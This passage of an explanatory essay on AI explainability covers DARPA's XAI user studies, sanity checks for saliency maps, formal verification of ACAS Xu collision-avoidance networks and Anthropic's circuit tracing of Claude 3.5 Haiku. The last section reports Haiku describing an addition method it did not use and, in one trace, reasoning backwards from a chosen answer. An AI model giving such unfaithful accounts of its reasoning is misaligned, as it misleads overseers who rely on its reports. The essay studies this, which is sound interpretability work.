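Of the 12,700 participants, 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 1,900 worked under a researcher's guidance. Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need them. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make users perform worse. In the Berkeley team's work on self-driving cars, letting users give the car advice in words raised their trust significantly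 more than explanations alone did.

These findings are believable, but the total of 12,700 makes them look firmer than they are. It combines many experiments on different tasks, and the slides don't report the effect sizes or how many studies found no effect. The result about advice also concerns trust in general. More trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable, and it leaves the operator of an unreliable system worse off.

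### Heat maps and their sanity checks

Several teams used heat maps, which colour an image according to how much each region influenced the output. In an interview for AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, Gunning described researchers using such techniques on a network they had trained to tell wolves from huskies. They found that the network relied on the snow whenever it classified an image as a wolf, because only the wolf photographs had snow in them. A user who sees this can guess where the network will fail.

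A heat map is about as useful as it can be here, because the highlighted region is so obviously wrong that it reveals the error. When the map highlights the animal, the user learns much less, and the map may have little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers one layer after another, starting at the output, and recomputed the map each time. Replacing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that describes that learning should change.

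Some maps did change, including those from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. Plain gradients record how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and Grad-CAM weights the network's later internal features by their effect on the output. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, barely changed when the researchers scrambled the higher layers. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces contours without any training.

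Some methods make a map by multiplying each pixel's brightness by its gradient, and such a map can look right for the wrong reason. For example, a white object on a black background could be a row of four pixels with brightness 0, 1, 1 and 0.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradients, trained network | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Resulting map | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
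| Gradients, random network | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Resulting map | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both maps highlight the object and ignore the background, so a viewer would find either one reasonable, although the random network is most sensitive to a background pixel.

The checks don't discredit all heat maps. Grad-CAM, which the XAI team at Raytheon BBN used, passed. But passing is weak evidence, since a pattern of noise that happened to depend on the weights would pass as well. The failures matter more than the passes for a programme that judged explanations largely by their effect on users, because people who like a neat outline of a dog will rate it highly whether or not the network behind it can recognise dogs.

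### Do explanations improve decisions?

Suppose a classifier is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A user who always follows it gets 80 right. A user who overrules it in 8 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, and in 3 of the 80 where it is right, gets 80 + 8 − 3 = 85. Explanations raise the user's score above the classifier's only if they help the user pick out the errors. If they just persuade the user to accept every answer, the score falls back to 80, though the user is probably more confident in the decisions.

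AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study of matching papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. The researchers used a simplified version of the task and showed some participants text highlighted by popular explanation methods. These participants were more confident, and most of them thought the highlights helped, but their decisions were statistically worse.

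For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge from written cases whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when accompanied by heat maps. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps, which highlighted regions irrelevant to the diagnosis, reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

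The heat maps should have alerted the clinicians to the model's bias, much as the snow did with the wolf classifier, but most of the damage happened anyway. The study used written cases, the clinicians had little practice with the maps, and training might help. Still, a hospital or an army that relies on explanations to catch a biased model would have to show that its training works.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference to these results.

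Explanations do sometimes help users. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reviews three studies in which people used an AI system to judge mushrooms, a task where a mistake could be fatal. Visual explanations led to more appropriate trust and more correct decisions. A plausible reason is that people can check a highlighted feature against the mushroom. Highlights on a page of text, or a patch of colour on an X-ray, may not give users anything to check.

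Averages may also hide differences between users. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) note that decisions can differ between people who enjoy effortful thinking and those who don't. They add that most research has concentrated on explanations that list the important features, so the poor results may partly reflect that style of explanation. Turek's finding that explanations need a hard enough task is consistent with this. Organisations that deploy an explanation can't assume it will help, though the evidence doesn't show that explanations are useless.

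### What the programme did not measure

DARPA's evaluators measured satisfaction and planned to measure appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The finding that explanations helped more when the AI erred is relevant to reliance. None of the evaluators' measures tested faithfulness directly. Users rated the accuracy of explanations, but those ratings reflect only plausibility.

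The programme deliberately judged explanations by how well they helped users. Gunning and Aha write that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it aids users. This choice makes sense if the goal is better decisions. It becomes a problem when a team's method can produce explanations that are helpful and true of the world but false of the model.

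The techniques DARPA favoured can produce explanations that don't match how the system reached its decision. Gunning's programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), gives the example of a sentence that justifies the label "Downy Woodpecker" by the bird's black and white colouring and red-spotted crown. A second network can learn to write such sentences from people's descriptions of birds. The sentence may accurately describe how a birdwatcher identifies the species even if the classifier relied on the tree bark in the background. The readable approximations have a similar weakness, and Gunning acknowledged in the AFCEA interview that they may not reproduce the exact algorithm inside the black box.

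The tests in which users predicted the system's output come closest to checking whether an explanation is true, but only if they include cases where a false explanation would lead users to the wrong prediction. For example, if an explanation says the system identifies a woodpecker by its red crown, a photograph of the bird away from any tree could reveal that the system was relying on the tree instead.

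### The case for the programme

Defenders can say that this asks too much of a four-year programme that began when most work on explanation had never involved users. Early on, the programme's psychologists gave developers terms to distinguish liking an explanation from understanding the system or performing better with it. The later trials rely on such distinctions, including the trials in which explanations did poorly. User studies have since become routine, and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) drew on 100 relevant articles.

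The programme also produced software. DARPA's 2016 programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, promised a library of toolkits that defence and commercial developers could build on, and the XAITK website continues that work. Carnegie Mellon researchers applied an XAI tool to classifiers an attacker had tampered with, and Turek reports that a person using the tool outperformed the automated detectors of September 2020.

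Research on explainable AI predates DARPA's programme. The agency's own call cites research from 1975 on explaining medical reasoning programs, and LIME appeared before the first contract. DARPA's funding enlarged the field and pushed it towards experiments with people, but it had less effect on practice. Three years after the programme ended, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) still found successful examples relatively scarce in real applications, despite a vast collection of algorithms.

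DARPA had meanwhile begun to fund Assured Autonomy, a programme to guarantee safety properties of vehicles and other machines that learn. Its 2018 budget document describes the programme as "an outgrowth" of XAI. Assured Autonomy's methods include formal verification, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on what an operator understands.

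## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Since 2017, researchers have used 45 small networks to test how much anyone can prove about a learned system. The networks come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The first proofs took from minutes to days. The best tools now settle each of the standard questions about these networks in under two minutes, without anyone having to work out what any unit does.

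### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu started as a lookup table. Its designers describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, by seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. They divided these into a grid of 120 million states and calculated a score for each of five advisories in each state. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which leaves the course unchanged, and weak and strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

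Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table took up over 2 GB, even after engineers had shrunk it by a factor of 180. Older avionics would need a version smaller than about 120 MB. A network trained to reproduce the table's scores took up 2.4 MB and, in simulation, outperformed the table on most measures of safety and efficiency.

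When trained with an ordinary measure of error, the network gave the same turning advisory as the table in only 72–74% of the states where the table called for a turn. The researchers then penalised errors more heavily if they could change which advisory ranked best, and agreement rose to 90–94%. Simulated encounters can't rule out a dangerous advisory in the states where the two still disagreed, or at one of the infinitely many inputs between the table's grid points.

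The version that researchers verify has 45 networks, one for each pairing of five possible previous advisories with nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units in six layers, and five outputs, which are scores for the possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. These networks are a research prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system's logic as a set of tables, and networks as one way to compress them.

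### One property in symbols

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have. According to the third, a network must not output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer. A proof needs numbers for "directly ahead" and "coming closer", so the property covers all inputs that meet these conditions:

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, where ρ is the distance in feet
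- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, where θ is the direction to the intruder in radians and 0 is straight ahead
- ψ ≥ 3.10, where ψ is the intruder's relative heading and π is exactly opposite
- v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, the two speeds in feet per second

For every such input, the scores must satisfy

COC > min(WL, WR, SL, SR)

where COC is the score for "clear of conflict" and the others are the scores for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. In other words, at least one turn must score better.

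The software searches for a counterexample, which here is an input that meets the conditions and for which the COC score is no higher than any of the other four scores. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

### How the search works

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the difficulty. It computes

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2, and we want to prove that y ≤ 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the smallest and largest value each unit can take. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. That doesn't prove the property. The upper limit of 2 is also impossible in practice, because it requires x to be 2 for the first unit and at most 1 for the second.

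The remedy is to split the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. Below 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. Above 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the property holds.

Each half is easy to check because no unit is left undecided, so the network reduces to a linear formula. But every undecided unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

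Reluplex is designed to avoid most of these splits. It starts with a trial value for every quantity in the network, allows inconsistencies between them, and repairs these one at a time. Suppose the question is whether y can reach 0.5. Starting from x = 0, the software raises the first unit's output to 0.5, which gives the desired y but no longer matches that unit's input. It then raises x to 0.5, which fixes the mismatch and leaves the second unit off. All the values are now consistent, so y can reach 0.5 when x = 0.5.

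Reluplex also uses the question to narrow down the possibilities. For y to reach 1.5, x must be at least 1.5, because the second unit can only subtract. But then the second unit must be on, so y is 1, which is a contradiction. Reluplex can therefore prove the property without splitting. In larger networks, it splits on a unit only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10% of the units, the tighter limits often determined whether each of the remaining units was on or off.

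Newer tools mostly replace each undecided unit with straight lines that lie above and below it, and carry these lines through the whole network. In the example, max(0, x − 1) is never less than x − 1, so y can never be more than x − (x − 1) = 1, which gives the bound without a split. The choice of line matters, since the equally valid lower limit of 0 only gives y ≤ 2. The tool α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically to get the tightest result, and splits only when this isn't enough. Other work extends the original method; *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, applies it to the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

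None of these methods is fast on every network, and probably none ever will be, because Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof turns a puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this for each of n conditions and add up the results, and the sum reaches n only if every condition holds. A program that could quickly verify any network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, and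 most computer scientists believe that no program can. The proof concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

### Ten days of computing

The results for the ten properties in 2017 were as follows. The times are totals over the networks that Reluplex managed to decide.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
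| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | All proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
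| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Altogether, Reluplex decided 166 of 171 cases in about ten days of computing. For the first property, it needed an average of about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. Katz and colleagues also tried five general-purpose solvers on eight simpler questions about two of the networks. None of the five could answer more than three questions within four hours, while Reluplex answered all eight in under 100 seconds each.

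The violation of property 8 was a real defect. The network disagreed with the lookup table on the counterexample input, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compare them every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved every ACAS Xu case within the 116-second limit, including those Reluplex had failed to solve. There were 186 cases, because the organisers checked the first four properties on all 45 networks. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

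The whole main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. This share depends heavily on which problems people submit. Almost a third of the cases come from a single benchmark with tiny networks that classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 91% of the rest. A simple tool that one organiser entered as a baseline solved 46% of the full set.

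The largest network, VGGNet-16, classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters. Its 18 properties require the classification to stay the same when the image changes slightly, in some cases at a single pixel and in others everywhere. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. Networks can also be hard to verify for reasons other than size. One benchmark uses two small image classifiers built as transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each has fewer than 80,000 parameters, with layers removed to make verification easier, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of the benchmark's cases.

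Another tool, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 cases in this benchmark, but the result deserves some caution. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The benchmark's designers removed most cases with counterexamples and warn that it may not expose faulty tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

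The software that produces a proof can have bugs. An AI coding assistant, directed by two researchers for two months, wrote most of the runner-up, Vibecheck. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the main track, but that doesn't prove it has no bugs. Ladner and colleagues want the competition eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### What a proof leaves open

A correct proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. In the third property above, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. A network that output "clear of conflict" here would obviously be defective, so the property is worth checking. But the advisories that could prevent the collision come much earlier, and this proof doesn't cover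 them.

A property can also be too strict. When 35 networks violated the second property, the researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. People had to decide whether the violations found by the software mattered.

Proving all ten properties would not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Each property covers a single advisory, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move in response. Some tools in the competition, such as CORA, can also verify a network together with a model of the machine it controls, but the result depends on how accurate that model is.

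Sensors cause another difficulty. The proof applies to exact distances and angles, but the aircraft only has estimates of them. ACAS Xu therefore computes scores for several possible positions of the intruder and chooses the advisory with the best weighted average. Suppose the intruder could be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, with equal probability, and lower scores are better:

| Possible position | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
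|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly left | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Slightly right | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 10 | 15 | 15 |

"Clear of conflict" isn't the best advisory for either position, so the network satisfies the property both times. But that advisory has the best average score, so the system as a whole outputs it. To rule this out, engineers would have to verify the averaging as well as the network, and show that the true position lies within the range the proof covers.

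Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. With standard double-precision numbers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). If two advisories have almost the same score, the order in which a chip adds the terms can determine which one the system selects. Reluplex itself uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It regularly checks that the accumulated error is small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result.

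Until 2026, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample overrules a proof only if it exactly meets the conditions when the organisers run the network on a specified version of the software. This makes the results reproducible, but different software on an aircraft could still round numbers differently.

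### Verified but not understood

The ten properties do not specify most of the networks' behaviour. If property 7's ranges for distance, angles and speeds are taken as the full set of inputs, property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of it. A network that always output "strong left" would satisfy property 3. Other properties rule out that network, but many different networks could still satisfy all ten.

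The 2026 competition added a benchmark called "monotonic ACAS Xu", with 50 cases based on the same family of networks. The tools found counterexamples in all 50. Ladner and colleagues don't yet describe the exact property, but the name suggests that an output should move in only one direction as an input increases. The earlier proofs concern different questions, so nobody could have predicted these results from them.

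A proof doesn't explain much about the behaviour it covers. It may consist of tens of thousands of cases, each with a list of which units are on and a calculation showing that the case contains no counterexample. An engineer can check every step and still not know why the network advises a left turn rather than a right turn in some encounter, or what it will do outside the stated range.

Explaining each of the network's 300 units is arguably unnecessary for safety if someone can write down all the behaviour that matters. ACAS Xu comes close to this ideal because it has a handful of inputs with physical meanings and a lookup table to compare the outputs with. Writing a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian" is much harder, so image benchmarks usually check whether small changes to an image alter its classification. That property is much easier to state, but checking it reveals little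 about how a network handles photographs unlike the ones tested. Where nobody can write down the right property, understanding the mechanism might reveal problems that verification would miss.

### What aviation regulators ask for

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It opened them to public comment for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The specifications build on EASA's earlier concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*.

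Level 1 covers AI that assists people, and Level 2 covers AI that works together with them. An unmanned aircraft that followed collision advisories without human involvement would seem to go beyond both. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

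In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA says developers should provide evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes defined requirements, verification, robustness tests, controls on the training data and monitoring of performance. A proof like those for ACAS Xu could supply part of the verification, but the developer would still have to justify the requirements and show that the aircraft stays within the declared domain. EASA also studied formal methods in a 2023 report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Collins contributed networks to the competition that predict when aircraft parts will wear out, and seven tools solved all 62 of their cases.

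In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap of non-binding principles for AI safety assurance. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. The ACAS Xu networks would be in the first group, and a proof about them stays valid as long as nobody changes their weights.

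## Tracing the computation inside a language model

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. No formula defines a good answer, so nobody can write a short list of properties for the model like the one researchers wrote for ACAS Xu. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have therefore tried to read the model's computation. In 2025 they published traces of how one of the company's commercial models reached particular answers, and they tested the traces by altering the model's activations partway through.

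### Three concepts in two units

Examining what activates each unit rarely works as a way to interpret a language model, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. On this account, a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, known as an internal feature, rather than to any one unit.

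For example, two units can represent three concepts. The units' activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and the concepts are arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. If Texas is (1, 0), chocolate is (−0.5, 0.87) and rabbits are (−0.5, −0.87), the first unit's activation is −0.5 for both chocolate and rabbits, so an observer who watches only that unit can't tell them apart.

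To read out a concept, we multiply the two activations by the coordinates of its arrow and add the products. The result is 1 if the activations match that arrow and −0.5 if they match a different concept's arrow. When several concepts are present, the activations are the sum of their arrows.

| Concepts present | Activations | Readouts: Texas, chocolate, rabbits | After setting negatives to zero |
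|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Texas and chocolate | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept present, the readout is exactly right after a unit that computes max(0, x) sets the negative values to zero. With two, the readout shows the right concepts at half their true strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and the information is lost.

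So superposition is worthwhile only if concepts rarely occur together. If each of the three concepts is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of them occur together in only about 1% of the cases in which any is present.

### Finding the directions

In a real network, researchers see the activations but don't know the arrows. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to find them. It takes in a list of activations x, computes a list of feature activations a, and uses these to build a reconstruction x̂:

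a = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Da

The columns of D are the candidate features, each with length 1. E and b determine how strongly each feature responds. There are usually many more features than there are units in the original network, and training adjusts E, b and D to minimise

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight.

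Without the penalty, nothing would lead the software to the true arrows. Four features that point right, left, up and down can reconstruct any point in the plane perfectly. But representing chocolate with them takes 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", a total of 1.37, while a feature that points along the chocolate arrow needs only 1. The penalty therefore favours the true directions, provided that the concepts are rare. As a side effect, it lowers every activation. For a single concept at full strength and λ = 0.2, the loss is smallest when the feature's activation is 0.9 rather than 1.

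Researchers name each feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most. The 16 million candidate features in the GPT-4 experiment came from a sparse autoencoder and left much of that model unexplained.

### From features to steps

A sparse autoencoder lists what a network represents at one point, but it doesn't show how the network got from one feature to the next. Language models are built from attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. Both kinds of layer add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position that all later layers can read.

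MLP layers make a language model's computation hard to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a feature from a sparse autoencoder typically combines a very large number of units, each of which may or may not switch on, so anyone tracing one feature's effect on another through the layer has to account for all of them. Dunefsky and colleagues explored a different tool, the transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input while using only a few active features at a time. It replaces the layer's computation, so researchers can work out one feature's influence on another directly from the weights.

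Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a version that spans the whole model. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(k) holds the activations of the features at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) converts them into a contribution to layer ℓ. Training minimises

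Loss = Σ ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖Dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here y(ℓ) is the layer's real output, ‖Dᵢ‖ is the combined length of everything feature i writes, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, making a strongly active feature even stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. About 235 of them were active at each token on average, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%. The best transcoder for an 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5%. When the researchers replaced that model's MLP layers with the transcoder, it still predicted the same next token for half of a set of test prompts. They had selected prompts that the original model completed correctly but without high confidence.

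### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features contributed to one output for one prompt. To build it, researchers run the original model and record each layer's attention patterns. They keep those patterns fixed and replace the MLP layers with the transcoder. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference, so the modified model produces exactly the same output as the original.

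With the attention patterns and a few scaling factors frozen, the influence of each active feature on the next is a simple product:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The input to a feature is the sum of the edges that lead into it. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 3 and an error node contributes 1, the total input to the "Austin" feature is 6, and the "Texas" feature accounts for a third of it.

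The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Software removes the least influential nodes, which typically makes the graph ten times smaller while reducing the behaviour it explains by about 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

The error nodes guarantee that the repaired model matches the original perfectly, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

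### How Haiku added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "calc: 36+59=", which the model completed with 95. The graph shows two main routes to the answer. One approximates the sum by combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other uses only the last digits. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

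Features like the one for 6 and 9 act as entries in a memorised addition table, and the network's structure makes some step of this kind necessary. Before the cut-off is applied, a feature's input is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step without such false alarms, so the network has to detect particular pairs first.

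Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. When they did this to the features for the final 6, the whole last-digit route weakened, while the features for "near 92" stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they reversed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. The researchers advise interpreting such number patterns cautiously.

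The answer 98 also doesn't distinguish this method from the one taught in school, because a pupil who misreads the 6 as a 9 would also get 39 + 59 = 98. The better evidence is that the "near 92" features stayed active. In the school method, the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones, so disrupting the ones should disturb the tens as well. In Haiku, the approximate size of the sum was largely independent of the last digits. A carry could still occur in the part of the computation missing from the graph.

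The same table entry is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. One is a list of academic references, where the next token is the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than another addition prompt would have given, because the role the researchers had inferred from arithmetic correctly predicted the effect in a different kind of text.

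### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this version of the prompt contained the same features as before, with the approximate and last-digit routes running in parallel.

Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 describes a correct method, but not the one it used. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add because training rewarded whatever weights gave the right sum, without requiring the method to match the explanation.

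A bank or an army that asks a language model to justify its recommendation could easily receive the same kind of explanation. Asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers doesn't solve the problem either. In another trace, Haiku started from a target answer and worked backwards to an intermediate number that would lead to it.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Haiku also correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by way of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both a route through Texas features and a direct connection.

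Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing the Texas features on the original prompt and activating California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still said Dallas. The researchers had chosen their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the result.

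The direct connection is less certain, because a cross-layer transcoder can create a shortcut that the original model does not use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 ICML paper, shows this in a small logical model whose computation the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with single steps that gave the same outputs.

The penalty in the loss function can encourage a transcoder to omit steps of the model's computation. Suppose a model computes A at one layer, B from A at the next, and C from B at a third. A faithful transcoder uses three active features, each writing an arrow of length 1 to one layer. With λ, c and all activations equal to 1, their total penalty is 3 × tanh(1), or about 2.28. But a single feature at the first layer could write all three arrows. Their combined length is √3, so the penalty is tanh(√3),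 or about 0.94. If A, B and C always occur together in the training text, the single feature reconstructs the outputs equally well, and the step from B to C disappears from the graph.

An intervention can reveal the mistake, because suppressing B in the original model would change C, while the graph predicts no change. The paper reports only preliminary evidence that this mistake occurs in real language models. But transcoders that work one layer at a time sometimes gave a very different account of the same behaviour, so a graph needs to be tested by intervention before anyone relies on its details.

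### How much the method covers

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases from that quarter, and even in those they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate of a quarter is their own impression, since nobody has an agreed measure of "satisfying".

Error nodes account for part of the gap. They influence the features after them but have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops. In one case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, with the words scrambled and oddly capitalised, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not tell what in the request had triggered the refusal.

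The method also leaves out how the model computes where to direct its attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for the year in which the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature marking the correct option was active there. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the main thing to explain. For a model that compares an application with a list of rules, the method could miss much of the important computation.

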